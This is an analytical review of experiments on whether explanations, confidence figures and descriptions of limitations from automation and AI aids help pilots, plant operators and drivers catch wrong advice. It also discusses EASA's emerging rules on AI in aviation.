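Operators can see from a confidence figure, but not from general instructions, which piece of advice is currently doubtful. The figure also takes very little time to read. In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues gave 56 students the same kind of instructions and showed half of them Caskade's confidence beside each recommendation.

The figure made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust. Students who saw it followed 61% of the wrong advice, while those who did not see it followed 51%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the figure helped anyone catch errors.

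This was a weak test of confidence information, because the confidence figures understated how much Caskade's accuracy varied. Caskade was right in all nine of the easiest scenarios that required a turn, but reported only 75–80% confidence in them. In the 12 hardest, it was right about 59% of the time and reported 65–69% confidence. Students may also have already known much of what the figures showed. Across both groups, they followed 81% of the advice in the easiest scenarios and 64% in the hardest.

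The experiment with 131 students and the Recommender, the aid for choosing between two vehicles, used more accurate labels. Advice labelled "highly confident" was right 90% of the time and advice labelled "somewhat confident" was right 60% of the time, and the students learned this in training. Reasons helped the students tell right advice from wrong, but the labels had no overall effect.

The students did use the labels, however. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, they rejected more of the wrong advice when the aid was only somewhat confident. They also rejected more of the right advice, took longer to decide and reported more workload. The labels changed how readily they agreed with the advice but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

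The labels could not have helped much, because someone who knows nothing else about two vehicles should accept any advice that is more likely to be right than wrong. That applies at 60% as well as at 90%, so the label would never change her choice. In McGuirl and Sarter's experiment on icing, by contrast, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots who routinely rejected it were usually right.

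A person who also examines the vehicles herself can gain something from the labels by agreeing more readily when confidence is high. Signal detection theory gives the bias that produces the most correct choices:

best c = −ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ d′

Here p is the share of advice that is right and d′ is the person's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 2, about the average in this experiment, the best bias is −1.10 for advice that is right 90% of the time and −0.20 for advice that is right 60% of the time. The table shows the highest accuracy a person with that sensitivity could reach, assuming two options and equal numbers of high- and low-confidence recommendations. The second row uses the icing aid's percentages as an illustration and is not a reconstruction of that experiment.

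| Advice right at high and low confidence | Best accuracy without labels | Best accuracy with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 87% | 89% |
| 89% and 25% | 84% | 90% |

Even perfect use of the Recommender's labels would have added only about 1.5 percentage points, which an experiment could easily miss. Confidence information is most useful when confidence sometimes falls low enough to reverse the decision. A low-confidence warning could still be useful for an aid that is nearly always right if the aid is usually wrong in some rare condition, such as after losing a sensor.

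The experimenters also hoped a low-confidence label would prompt students to study the reasons more closely. They found no sign of this, since the labels had much the same effect on accuracy with either display.

Confidence information may be more useful to busier people. The same paper mentions experiments in which graded alarms ("OK", "potentially too high", "too high") worked better than two-state alarms. Participants had a second task that the automation did not help with, and may have relied on the grading because they had less time to check. Pilots are often similarly busy, so the result with students could understate how useful confidence information is in a cockpit.

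### Always on display or on request

Showing explanations only on request keeps the screen clear until an operator wants one. It might also improve decisions, because operators who ask for reasons presumably think they are worth reading. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea in two new experiments, which they later pooled with four earlier ones. Students used the Recommender's basic display, a fuller display that gave its reasons, and a version that let them choose between the two.

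In the first experiment, 73 students looked at each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and chose a display before they saw the advice. In the second, 88 students started each mission with the basic display and could click for the reasons at any time. Students chose the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second.

Individuals varied widely around these averages. In the second experiment, 21 students never asked for the reasons and 12 asked every time. Designers therefore cannot assume that an explanation available on request will reach everyone who needs it.

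Students in the first experiment asked more often when a mission looked hard. They rated the difficulty of the missions on which they asked at an average of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the missions on which they kept the basic display. Risk made little difference, as they asked on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones.

Letting students choose whether to see the reasons did not make them significantly better at telling right advice from wrong than either fixed display did. In the first experiment, they accepted 88% of the right advice with the basic display, 92% when the reasons were always visible, and 91% when they could choose, even though they then opened the reasons on fewer than half of the missions. Having the choice did not lead them to reject significantly more of the wrong advice in either experiment.

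These experiments cannot show whether the reasons helped on the missions where students asked for them. Those missions were probably harder, so comparing them with the others would be misleading. Experimenters could test this by granting a random half of the requests and comparing the results.

Tatasciore and colleagues mention one earlier study of explanations on request, in which participants asked for them on 68% of trials. These participants decided faster and reported more trust than those who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and they were about equally accurate. However, compulsory steps are a weak comparison, and the study does not show that requesting explanations is better than having them already displayed.

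A more basic limitation of explanations on request is that people ask for them when they expect difficulty. In the first experiment, students had not yet seen any advice when they chose, so they could not ask in response to surprising advice. In the second they could do so, but most of those who used the option said they based their choice on how hard the mission looked. A wrong recommendation on an easy-looking mission would give them no reason to ask. Similarly, a pilot who sees nothing odd about a recommended airport will not call up the reasons for it.

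Explanations on request are therefore suited to cases where the automation does something that puzzles the operator, such as levelling an aircraft off early. They are less suitable as a safeguard against advice that is wrong but plausible. For that, the system would have to point out the problem without being asked, for example by warning that two sensors disagree.

### Explaining where the automation is weak

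The pilots in Layton's experiment on routes around storms needed to know about the computer's limits more than its reasons. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) directly tested information about such limits in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*.

In two experiments, participants controlled a changing system with advice from an AI. One group learned about a specific weakness of the AI, including where it could make errors, and another had the same support without this information. The second experiment was more demanding and added a third group that worked without AI.

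Participants who knew about the weakness performed better, particularly when the AI was wrong. Giving reasons usually did not provide this benefit in the Recommender experiments. Knowing about the weakness did not reduce participants' trust once they had used the system. In the second experiment, participants also did better with AI support than without it.

One likely explanation is that people who know an agent's weakness know what to check. A controller who knows that an agent overestimates how fast heavy aircraft climb can concentrate on clearances that depend on a climb and give less attention to the rest.

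*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports more mixed results from tasks unrelated to operators' work. People judged reviews, satellite images and pictures of birds with help from an AI, and some also read descriptions of how it behaved on particular kinds of case. With the descriptions, overall accuracy improved on the reviews and the birds. In the bird task, they helped people correct AI errors that most others missed. Accuracy did not improve significantly on the satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate and the AI was considerably worse.

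More consistently, people who read the descriptions relied more on the AI in cases the descriptions did not cover. That is sensible if the descriptions are complete, but if they omit a weakness, people will check the AI less in the cases where that weakness matters. Boeing assumed that MCAS was fail-safe, so a list of weaknesses based on that assumption would probably have omitted the system's dependence on a single sensor.

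Designers could reduce this risk by updating the list as operators report new problems, much as air traffic controllers already warn one another about their tools.

### Feedback after the decision

Operators can also learn about an aid's weaknesses by finding out afterwards whether its advice was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines experiments in which an AI advised people. Together, the person and the AI tended to do better than the better of the two alone when people received both explanations and feedback, but worse when they received explanations without feedback.

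These are associations across studies that differed in other ways, so they do not prove that feedback made the difference. Feedback could plausibly help, though, because someone who learns that the advice was wrong can work out which part of the explanation to distrust, instead of judging it only by how convincing it sounded.

Students using Caskade and the Recommender received feedback after every trial, but operators often get none. The gains students made with the Recommender's reasons might therefore be smaller in real operations. Airlines and plant owners could provide some of this feedback in simulator training, where instructors can tell crews which advice was wrong and what in the explanation should have alerted them.

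### Adapting explanations to the operator's state

Since explanations can distract busy people, a system could in principle show less when the operator is overloaded and more when she has time to spare. Vogl and colleagues take a step in this direction by advising designers to save the automation's reasoning for quieter moments. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest instead that the display rate the difficulty of each mission, possibly from the operator's own past performance, to help her decide when to ask for reasons.

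The evidence for either proposal is indirect, because none of the experiments described so far compared explanations that adapt to the operator with fixed ones. In the Army experiment, the automation adapted to the pilots' estimated workload, but the panel explaining it did not.

The Army experimenters could estimate workload with a computer model because they had designed all four tasks themselves, but a system in a real cockpit would have to infer workload from less certain signs, such as heart rate or pupil size.

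Automation failures often cause high workload, so a system that withholds explanations from busy operators might withhold them just when the operators need to understand what it is doing. During the MCAS activations, for example, such a system would have measured a high workload and withheld its explanations from the pilots.

Frequent changes to the display may also make it harder to use. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect this happened when their basic and fuller displays alternated at random. A display that switched according to heart rate would be even harder to anticipate. It could also cause a new kind of mode confusion, since an operator might not know whether a reason was missing because nothing was wrong or because the system had classified her as busy.

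Adapting to the situation instead, as the collision avoidance system TCAS does, avoids some of these problems. TCAS doesn't have to estimate how busy the pilots are, and pilots can learn in training what it will show and when.

### What the rules require

Rules and guidelines set different standards for how much designers should explain. The table compares requirement 25.1302 of the certification rules for large airliners, the nuclear guidance by O'Hara and colleagues, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's approach to AI (EASA, 2026).

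| Source | Applies to | What users should get |
|---|---|---|
| 25.1302 | Equipment that airline crews use in the cockpit | Behaviour that is predictable and unambiguous |
| O'Hara and colleagues | Displays for automatic systems in nuclear plants | Help in telling whether a fault lies in the automation or in the systems connected to it |
| EASA | AI across aviation | The information needed to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs |

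The cockpit requirement concerns how equipment behaves, so a designer could meet it without explaining anything, for example with an autopilot that always did the obvious thing. For more complicated automation, the experiment by Feary and colleagues provides some support for meeting the requirement with clearer displays, since pilots trained with less ambiguous labels could better predict what those labels would show next. The experiment provides little evidence on whether designers should also give reasons.

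The nuclear guidance has the most relevant evidence from professionals. The simulator experiments with licensed crews generally support it for single devices, but not for an agent that runs a whole start-up. A more direct test would count how often crews correctly trace a fault to the automation or to the plant.

EASA's approach depends on how much the AI does. At Level 1 the AI assists people, at Level 2 it decides or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation, it can operate with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA wants explanations to be "fit for the safety and operational context" and does not prescribe one format for all systems.

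The research on time pressure is consistent with that principle, but the principle is worded too generally for an experiment to confirm or refute. The requirement to convey limitations is more specific, and the experiments by Rieger and colleagues support it. Explaining outputs and the reasoning behind them is a harder case, because EASA warns that operators may trust a system too much as well as too little, and the Recommender's reasons made students more inclined to agree with it. A designer could therefore satisfy a demand for explanations while making excessive trust worse. EASA partly guards against this by advising authorities to consider explanations together with training, alerts and the ability to override the system.

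These expectations are not yet binding rules. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, which covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA says the proposal responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. The comment period closed in March 2026. As of 10 September 2026, EASA had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*).

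In June 2026, EASA also released a new draft of its technical guidance for a ten-week consultation. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where EASA notes that the human user may be in another place or not present. Most research on explanations assumes that the operator is already watching. A remote operator who joins only when something goes wrong would first need a summary of what the system has done. The experiments with pilots and control room crews show little about what that summary should contain.

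Developers are already designing systems to meet these expectations. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, was a finalist in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September. It helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. According to Ryan, the company intends the crew, who remain responsible for the decision, to be able to trace the system's reasoning. The emphasis on comparing options resembles the continuous support that Zhang and colleagues tested with pilots, for which there is some evidence. Whether crews can trace the reasoning well enough to notice a mistake is a separate question.

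EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the human role they expect is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. For an aid that gives advice, an applicant could answer by having crews use it in a simulator at a realistic pace, making some of its advice wrong, and reporting how much of the wrong advice the crews rejected.

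## Is it the reason that helps, or any added information?

Few experiments can confirm that operators benefit from knowing the reasons for what automation does, because most of them tested displays that added reasons together with predictions, status information or better graphics. Regulators who ask for explanations assume that this benefit exists. Four reviews of this research since 2020 reached conclusions ranging from large benefits to no demonstrable improvement in performance.

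### What the reviews found

Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft (2020), in *Agent Transparency*, examined five experiments based on the SAT model or a similar model for robots. Van de Merwe and colleagues summarise the findings as emerging evidence that people use automation more accurately when it is more transparent, and weaker evidence that they have better situation awareness. In one experiment, pupil size suggested a higher workload. More transparency did not consistently improve performance.

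The experiments conflicted even on simple ratings of trust and usability. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that participants in Mercado's vehicle experiment trusted the agent more only when it also stated its uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues tested a robot that accompanied an infantry squad, and found that trust rose when the robot gave its reasons but did not rise further when it added its uncertainty. Mercado's participants found the display more usable with reasons and uncertainty, whereas adding uncertainty made a similar display by Stowers and colleagues seem less usable.

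Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely. They screened 1,575 papers, read 59 in full and kept 17. Greater transparency improved awareness and performance or left them unchanged in most of these, and it raised workload in only two. The results were less clear where people only monitored the automation. Most of those experiments gave participants no way to intervene, so there was little performance to measure.

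Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) calculated average effects from a much larger collection of studies. The table gives their figures as reported by Short (2026) in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

| Effect of more transparency on | Overall | Routine tasks | When the automation fails |
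|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency reduced errors in both situations, but by less than half as much when the automation failed. The increase in dependence was about four times as large. Similarly, reasons helped students using the Recommender accept right advice more than they helped them reject wrong advice.

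Rajabiyazdi (2023) reaches the least favourable conclusion, in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. She found 46 eligible experiments and pooled ten that measured task performance with and without one additional type of information. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she writes that these ten do not support the claim that transparency improves performance on average. ToRCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group that hosted a talk on her findings, reports that even systems used in similar settings gave contradictory results.

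### Why the reviews disagree

One reason is that the reviews cover different experiments. Van de Merwe and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed experiments on safety-critical work, published by early January 2021. Bhaskara's 2017 review includes Wright's convoy experiments, in which telling participants the age of a report brought complacency back. None of the 17 experiments van de Merwe and colleagues describe uses the convoy task, which helps explain why they found no case of transparency making decisions less accurate. The review by Sargent and colleagues covers 81 studies by Rajabiyazdi's count, nearly five times as many. All four reviews predate the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory's experiment with 24 aviators.

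The reviewers also combined results in different ways. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate average effects because the experimenters had reported their statistics too inconsistently, so they recorded only whether each experiment found an improvement, a decline or no effect. This method can make effects of the same size look contradictory. If explanations improved scores by half a standard deviation in two experiments, the difference would be statistically significant with 50 people in each group (p ≈ 0.01) but not with 20 (p ≈ 0.12), and the reviewers would record "no effect" for the smaller experiment. The 17 experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, so some of their null results may be due to small samples.

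Averaging avoids that problem. Rajabiyazdi expressed each result as Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations:

d = (average score with transparency − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

She then took a weighted average of these values, assuming that the true effect varies from study to study. This assumption matters to designers because a display that helps on average may still do harm in a particular system. For example, if the average d were 0.3 and the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.4 (both figures are invented), about 95% of systems would have a true effect between −0.5 and 1.1, and transparency would worsen performance in nearly a quarter of all systems.

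Sargent and colleagues could therefore be right that transparency helps on average, even if Rajabiyazdi is right that there is little evidence for it as a general design principle. Her result does not show that transparency has no effect, because ten experiments with varied results leave a lot of uncertainty. She also had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias. If researchers tend not to publish disappointing results, the true benefit is probably smaller than the published experiments suggest.

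The reviews are even harder to compare because the experimenters measured different things. "Performance" can mean accuracy, speed, the number of faults detected or the number of goals achieved. Sargent and colleagues also averaged trust and dependence, which can rise whether or not they are warranted. Only five of the 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues measured awareness, workload and performance together. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* reports only a moderate association between awareness and performance, so reviewers cannot safely infer one of these measures from another.

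Most of the participants were not professional operators either. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people from outside the profession concerned, typically students or local residents, and one did not specify. Van de Merwe and colleagues classify the participants in the other four as experts, but in two of those the experts were car drivers. Only two experiments used professional operators, one with nuclear control room crews and one with the airline pilots who tested NASA's flight planner. The promising trend in this review therefore comes mainly from people with little experience of the task.

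### Displays that added several things at once

Even if the reviewers agreed on the size of the benefit, they could not attribute it to the reasons, because in all 17 experiments the more transparent display added information to the plainer one, often several kinds at once. In one experiment with uncrewed vehicles, the additions included text boxes, bullet points, colours, faded icons and a sprocket-shaped graphic. Participants who chose better with such a display may have used the reasons or may have found the options easier to compare.

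Some of the gains in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues did not involve reasons. People supervising uncrewed aircraft had better awareness when they could see an aircraft's past, present or projected flight path. Awareness also improved when the aircraft sent messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path." From this message, the operator learns what the automation can still do and which job is now hers, but not why the automation did anything.

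Sargent and colleagues also defined transparency broadly. According to Short, they included general explanations of how a system works, ratings of its confidence, and the raw data behind its predictions. Short tested the effect of showing raw data in two experiments, in which 208 and 163 people used a snowfall forecast to decide whether a school should close. The forecast was right either 70% or 90% of the time, and was shown with or without the data behind it. The data tended to help most when the forecast was less reliable. But people who have the data can make their own forecast, which is different from learning why the system made its prediction.

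Rajabiyazdi's pooled comparison comes closer to separating the effects of different types of information, because each experiment added only one type. But that type could be the automation's status in one experiment and its reasoning in another. Her average therefore estimates the effect of adding one more type of information, regardless of which type it is.

### Experiments that come closer to the reason

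Gegoff and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They showed 96 of their 142 students the same graphs with and without a recommendation, and the graphs significantly improved choices only when there was a recommendation to explain. This suggests that information is more useful when it explains something, but the contrast was tentative.

Rajabiyazdi's own experiment was less encouraging, as she found no evidence that presenting a decision aid's rationale improved users' reliance on the aid or their performance. However, her sample of 24 chemical engineering students could easily have missed a modest benefit. The aid, which she built, used machine learning to judge the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator in a hydraulic system. The students used it to decide which of three states a component was in, from no need for replacement to immediate replacement. The aid presented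 its rationale as a graph of how much each measurement had counted, as a set of decision rules, or as both.

Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment with a squad robot. Participants' awareness did not improve when the display also showed the factors behind its information. They were only monitoring the robot, so they may have had little use for its reasons.

*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* compares telling people what a robot is doing with also telling them why. In this online experiment, 72 people carried out simulated search and rescue tasks with a virtual robot. The robot either stayed silent, reported what it was doing, reported both what it was doing and why, or adapted its messages to time pressure and relevance. People trusted the robot more and understood it better when it communicated, and there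 was no evidence that messages or added explanations increased their workload. The general benefit of communication fits the idea that many kinds of information can help.

Adding an explanation to a status message also makes the message longer, so any benefit could come from the extra information rather than the reason itself. This problem affects the nuclear experiment that compared "what failed" with "what failed and why". It also affects *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, which compared "what" with "what + why" messages for drivers. A driving experiment that tested "how" and "why" messages separately partly avoids the problem.

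### When the purpose is already obvious

Guznov, Lyons and colleagues (2020) tested a much smaller addition in *Robot Transparency and Team Orientation Effects on Human–Robot Teaming*. Participants remotely supervised a ground robot and put it back on its track whenever it strayed. The robot sent text messages about what it perceived and what it was doing, for example that it saw an obstacle on the right and was turning left. In a fuller version of the message, it added that it was turning to avoid a collision.

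Adding words to a message does not necessarily help people. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, adding the purpose raised participants' reported workload without improving their situation awareness. Guznov and colleagues also tried messages in which the robot wrote "we" to sound like a member of the team. These brought no benefit and may have done some harm.

The experiment is weak evidence against giving reasons, though, because the shorter message already contained one. Anyone told that a robot has detected an obstacle and is turning away can guess that it is doing so to avoid a collision. Knowing this also does little to help someone notice that the robot has left its track. The reason for an early level-off is much harder to guess, so a pilot is more likely to benefit from seeing it.

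It is also unclear where "to avoid a collision" belongs in the SAT model. Van de Merwe and colleagues treat it as a projected outcome (level 3), but it could equally be the robot's goal (level 1).

### The case against the SAT model, and for using it anyway

Skraaning and colleagues raised this kind of uncertainty when they criticized the model in 2020. They found that researchers had put similar information at different levels in different displays, and sometimes at more than one level in the same display. Experiments meant to test the same level may therefore have tested different things.

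The Recommender experiments illustrate the difficulty. Gegoff and colleagues matched the aid's final scores broadly to level 2 and their calculation to level 3, because the calculation projects how conditions such as traffic will affect each vehicle. Another designer could reasonably treat the calculation as reasoning and put it at level 2.

Skraaning and colleagues also asked whether the model's predictions had come true. Their findings were as follows.

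| Outcome | Results of experiments on the SAT model |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes as predicted, but results did not always follow the expected trend from level to level, including in Wright's experiments |
| Workload | Weak and not significant, or large for only some parts of the workload rating (Guznov) |
| Trust | Convincing in Selkowitz's experiment, but limited to particular blocks of data in Mercado's |
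| Situation awareness | No results from Mercado, Stowers or Wright's 2015 study; some small effects as predicted in Selkowitz's; no effect in Guznov's |

They concluded that it would be premature to treat the model as validated. This seems right, though the evidence on awareness may be slightly better than they suggest. They give Selkowitz's effects as η² = 0.6–0.7 and call them small. Since η² cannot exceed 1, effects of that size would be very large. The figures are probably a misprint for 0.06–0.07, which would be medium-sized by the usual rule of thumb.

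Skraaning and colleagues also wanted experimenters to include a baseline display with none of the model's information. Without that baseline, an experiment can show that three levels of information work better than one, but not that any of them works better than an ordinary display.

These are good reasons not to rely on the model to predict performance, but designers can still use it as a checklist. Gegoff and colleagues designed their displays with it as a guide, and also consulted specialists at Australia's defence science agency who knew how people manage uncrewed vehicles. A designer who went through the three levels for a flight management system would notice that the cockpit shows the current altitude but not the reason for an early level-off. She would still have to test whether adding the reason helps pilots, because she cannot learn that from the model.

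### How to isolate the reason

To learn whether reasons help in themselves, experimenters would have to keep the rest of the display the same. They could show a short message in the same place, in the same type size and with the same number of words, and change only what it contains. For the early level-off, these eight-word messages would do:

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Status | Autopilot holding 10,000 feet in altitude hold mode |
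| Reason | The speed limit below here is 250 knots |
| Both | Altitude hold mode: limit below is 250 knots |

Airline pilots trained on the system would fly with each version in varying order, and with no message as a baseline. If any relevant information helps, pilots should do better with the status message than with none, and about as well as with the reason. If the reason has value of its own, they should do better with the reason than with the status message. If pilots need to connect the status and the reason, the combined message should work best, even though it leaves fewer words for each.

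Messages of equal length can still differ in how informative they are. A status message that only repeated the altitude would be a poor comparison for the reason, because pilots can already read the altitude on an instrument. The status message above therefore includes the mode. Experimenters could also time pilots reading each message beforehand, in case one takes longer to understand.

Some of the automated actions would have to be wrong. The software might hold the aircraft at 10,000 feet because of the speed limit when the aircraft had already slowed to 240 knots. A pilot who read the reason could check it against the airspeed and continue the descent. In another case, a faulty sensor could make both the software and the pilot's main display show 290 knots. The reason would then look sound unless the pilot compared it with a second airspeed indicator. Using both kinds of error would show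 whether reasons help pilots catch the mistakes they reveal, and whether they mislead pilots when the underlying data are wrong.

The main results would be how often pilots correctly left the automation alone, how often they correctly overrode it, and how quickly they did so. Experimenters could also stop the simulation and ask what the aircraft would do next. Their questions should not reuse the wording of the messages, because doing so probably biased the MD-11 experiment.

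The experiment would need more professionals than most researchers have recruited. If every pilot used both versions, experimenters would need about 34 pilots to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. With 12 pilots, as in the flight planner experiment, the difference would have to be nearly 0.9 standard deviations for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

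Making the errors realistic would be harder. If the automation were wrong in four of every 20 scenarios, experimenters could collect enough decisions, but pilots would soon learn to check every message, so the results would show how much reasons help pilots who read them. To find out whether pilots still read the reasons when the automation is nearly always right, experimenters could add a long session with a single unannounced error near the end.

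## Do the findings carry over to drivers of automated cars?

People deal with automated cars as drivers who must be ready to take over, as passengers, and as remote supervisors. A person's role depends partly on the car's automation level, as defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. These levels are unrelated to the SAT levels or EASA's. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, she may look away but must take over when the car signals her to. At Level 4, the car drives without her help within its operating conditions, so she is effectively a passenger. A remote supervisor watches several cars from a control room and sends help when one gets stuck.

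A passenger may want an explanation for reassurance, but a driver or remote supervisor may need one to decide whether to step in. The remote supervisor's work is closest to supervisory control in aviation and process control, because she monitors automation full-time and does not drive the cars herself.

### Learning where the car will fail

The best evidence that explanations help drivers intervene comes from Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*. They simulated a Level 3 car that could not handle curves with a radius below 230 metres or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres. The car signalled the driver to take over ten seconds before it reached one of these limits. The 45 participants, aged 22 to 28, read about the limits in a manual and then drove through 13 situations, eight of which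 led to a takeover request.

One group of 15 heard only "Take over!" Another also heard the cause, as in "Sharp curve, take over!" The last group heard the cause, and then a ten-second explanation after they had dealt with the curve or fog and switched the automation back on. For a curve, the explanation was that the car has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when the radius is below 230 metres.

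In the final situation, the car approached a sharp curve in clear weather, and the automation switched itself off without issuing a request. A driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later.

| | Request only | Request and cause | Request, cause and later explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score on a test of the car's limits (out of 13) | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Took over before the automation switched off (out of 15) | 4 | 5 | 12 |
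| Crashed (out of 15) | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Hearing the cause improved drivers' knowledge but did little to help them when the car failed to issue a takeover request. The improvement seems to have come from the later explanation. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Delaying the explanation made sense because it lasted ten seconds and would have filled the whole interval between the request and the curve.

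The later explanation combined a reason with an exact limit, and drivers heard such explanations up to eight times, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the reason, the limit or the repetition helped. The result resembles the finding by Rieger and colleagues that people did better when they knew an AI's specific weakness. It also suggests that a manual is not enough, because every driver had read about the limits beforehand. Matsuo and colleagues cite research by Zhou and colleagues in which advance instruction helped drivers respond to their first request, but drivers soon forgot it.

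The conditions were favourable in other ways. Drivers had no other task, whereas a Level 3 driver might be watching a film. They also encountered the car's limits in most of the 13 situations and faced the failure in the same session. Someone who rarely has to take over might hear the explanation once a month and have forgotten the limit by the time it matters. The groups were also small, and the drivers who heard the later explanation did not take over significantly earlier than those who heard only the cause (p = 0.07).

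Explanations may also affect how well drivers steer after taking over. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) reports a Level 3 simulator experiment with 64 drivers. Takeover times were not significantly shorter with an explanatory interface than with a basic one, but variation in steering angle was 58% lower. The experiment compared whole interfaces, so the explanations alone may not have produced the steadier steering.

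### Messages about how and why

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested what a car should tell its driver when it brakes for an obstacle. In a simulator, 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a car that could brake automatically in an emergency. They heard "Car is braking" (how), "Obstacle ahead" (why), "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" (both), or nothing.

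Students who heard only how the car was acting ran over the edge of the road most often, an average of 2.81 times, while those who heard both how and why did so least often, an average of 1.06 times. Hearing only why made no difference compared with hearing no message, although the paper's abstract reports that it led to better driving.

A plausible explanation is that "Car is braking" adds little to what a driver can already feel, while "Obstacle ahead" tells her where to look. But the researchers compared six measures of driving and found a difference on only one, so that difference could be due to chance. Running over the road edge is also a poor measure of whether a driver can judge the automation's decision to brake. The students steered the car themselves, so they were not supervising it as a Level 2 or Level 3 driver does.

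The students accepted the system more when they heard the reason. Koo and colleagues also conclude that the combined message caused the most negative feelings, but their figures are confusing. They describe higher scores as more positive, yet report a higher score for the combined message (15.57) than for the messages they say felt best (11.75).

A car might also act against the driver's wishes. In *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving*, Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) simulated future cars that could block a driver's control or take it away in immediate danger. The 46 participants read a text message after each intervention. Messages that included the reason improved understanding, trust and appropriate reliance more than messages about who had control. However, participants judged the car's behaviour mainly by the traffic situation and only slightly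 by the text, perhaps because they could see the danger through the windscreen.

### More trust without better takeovers

The difference between trust and oversight is clearest when a car fails without warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested head-up displays, which project images onto the driver's view of the road, with 48 drivers of a Level 2 car. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw the car's planned path as a green line, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each driver then met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The displays showed these failures only as a missing box or a path that ran into the hazard.

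Although the car failed repeatedly, drivers who saw its planned path trusted it more than those with no display, whether or not they also saw the boxes. The increases were about 16 and 21 points, on a scale where the average rating was 46. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness higher. But the type of display had no significant overall effect on whether drivers took over in time, which they did in about 85% of the recorded failures.

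With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which projecting the planned path on the windscreen improved takeovers after silent failures. Their statistical model also suggests that displays can help indirectly by raising awareness. But drivers rated their own awareness after each event, so a successful takeover may have raised their ratings.

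Explanations could also make drivers too willing to obey. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, a small humanoid robot asked 30 drivers to take over in a simulated Level 3 car. Half of them received only accurate information from it, while a third of what the other half received was false. One robot told drivers what was happening and why in a single message, and another told them only what was happening unless they asked for more.

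Drivers obeyed the accurate and inaccurate robots about equally often when they heard full messages, but obeyed the inaccurate robot less when they had to ask for reasons. The researchers conclude that explanations kept drivers from matching their trust to the robot's reliability. This would fit the Recommender experiments, in which students agreed more readily when they saw reasons. However, the evidence is weak because drivers refused only nine of 240 requests, and a false detail did not necessarily make a request unjustified.

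Other results from the experiment are equally hard to interpret. Drivers took over more slowly with the inaccurate robot (2.45 seconds, compared with 1.54 for the accurate one), whichever kind of message they heard. Those with the inaccurate robot reached higher speeds after full messages than after the other kind, about 90 km/h compared with 85. But everyone heard the full messages first, so practice may explain the differences between the two kinds of message. Nine drivers never asked for more information, which again shows that explanations on request do not reach everyone.

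### Passengers who want reassurance

For passengers, trust and comfort are reasonable goals in themselves. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) had 32 people ride in a simulated Level 4 car that encountered unexpected events. Depending on the condition, the car gave no explanation, explained its action seven seconds beforehand, explained it within a second afterwards, or gave its reason and asked permission to act. A typical advance message was "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."

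Participants trusted the car most and liked it better when they heard the explanation in advance. When the researchers averaged the ratings for explanations given before and after the action, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Workload and anxiety did not differ significantly. Timing evidently mattered, but advance messages also warned people that the car was about to slow down or change course, and the same warning without a reason might have reassured them just as well. Each version also came with different traffic events, which could have influenced the ratings.

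Participants did not trust the car more when it asked for permission than when it explained its actions in advance. They rated the car that asked as less intelligent, and Du and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought it could not make decisions on its own.

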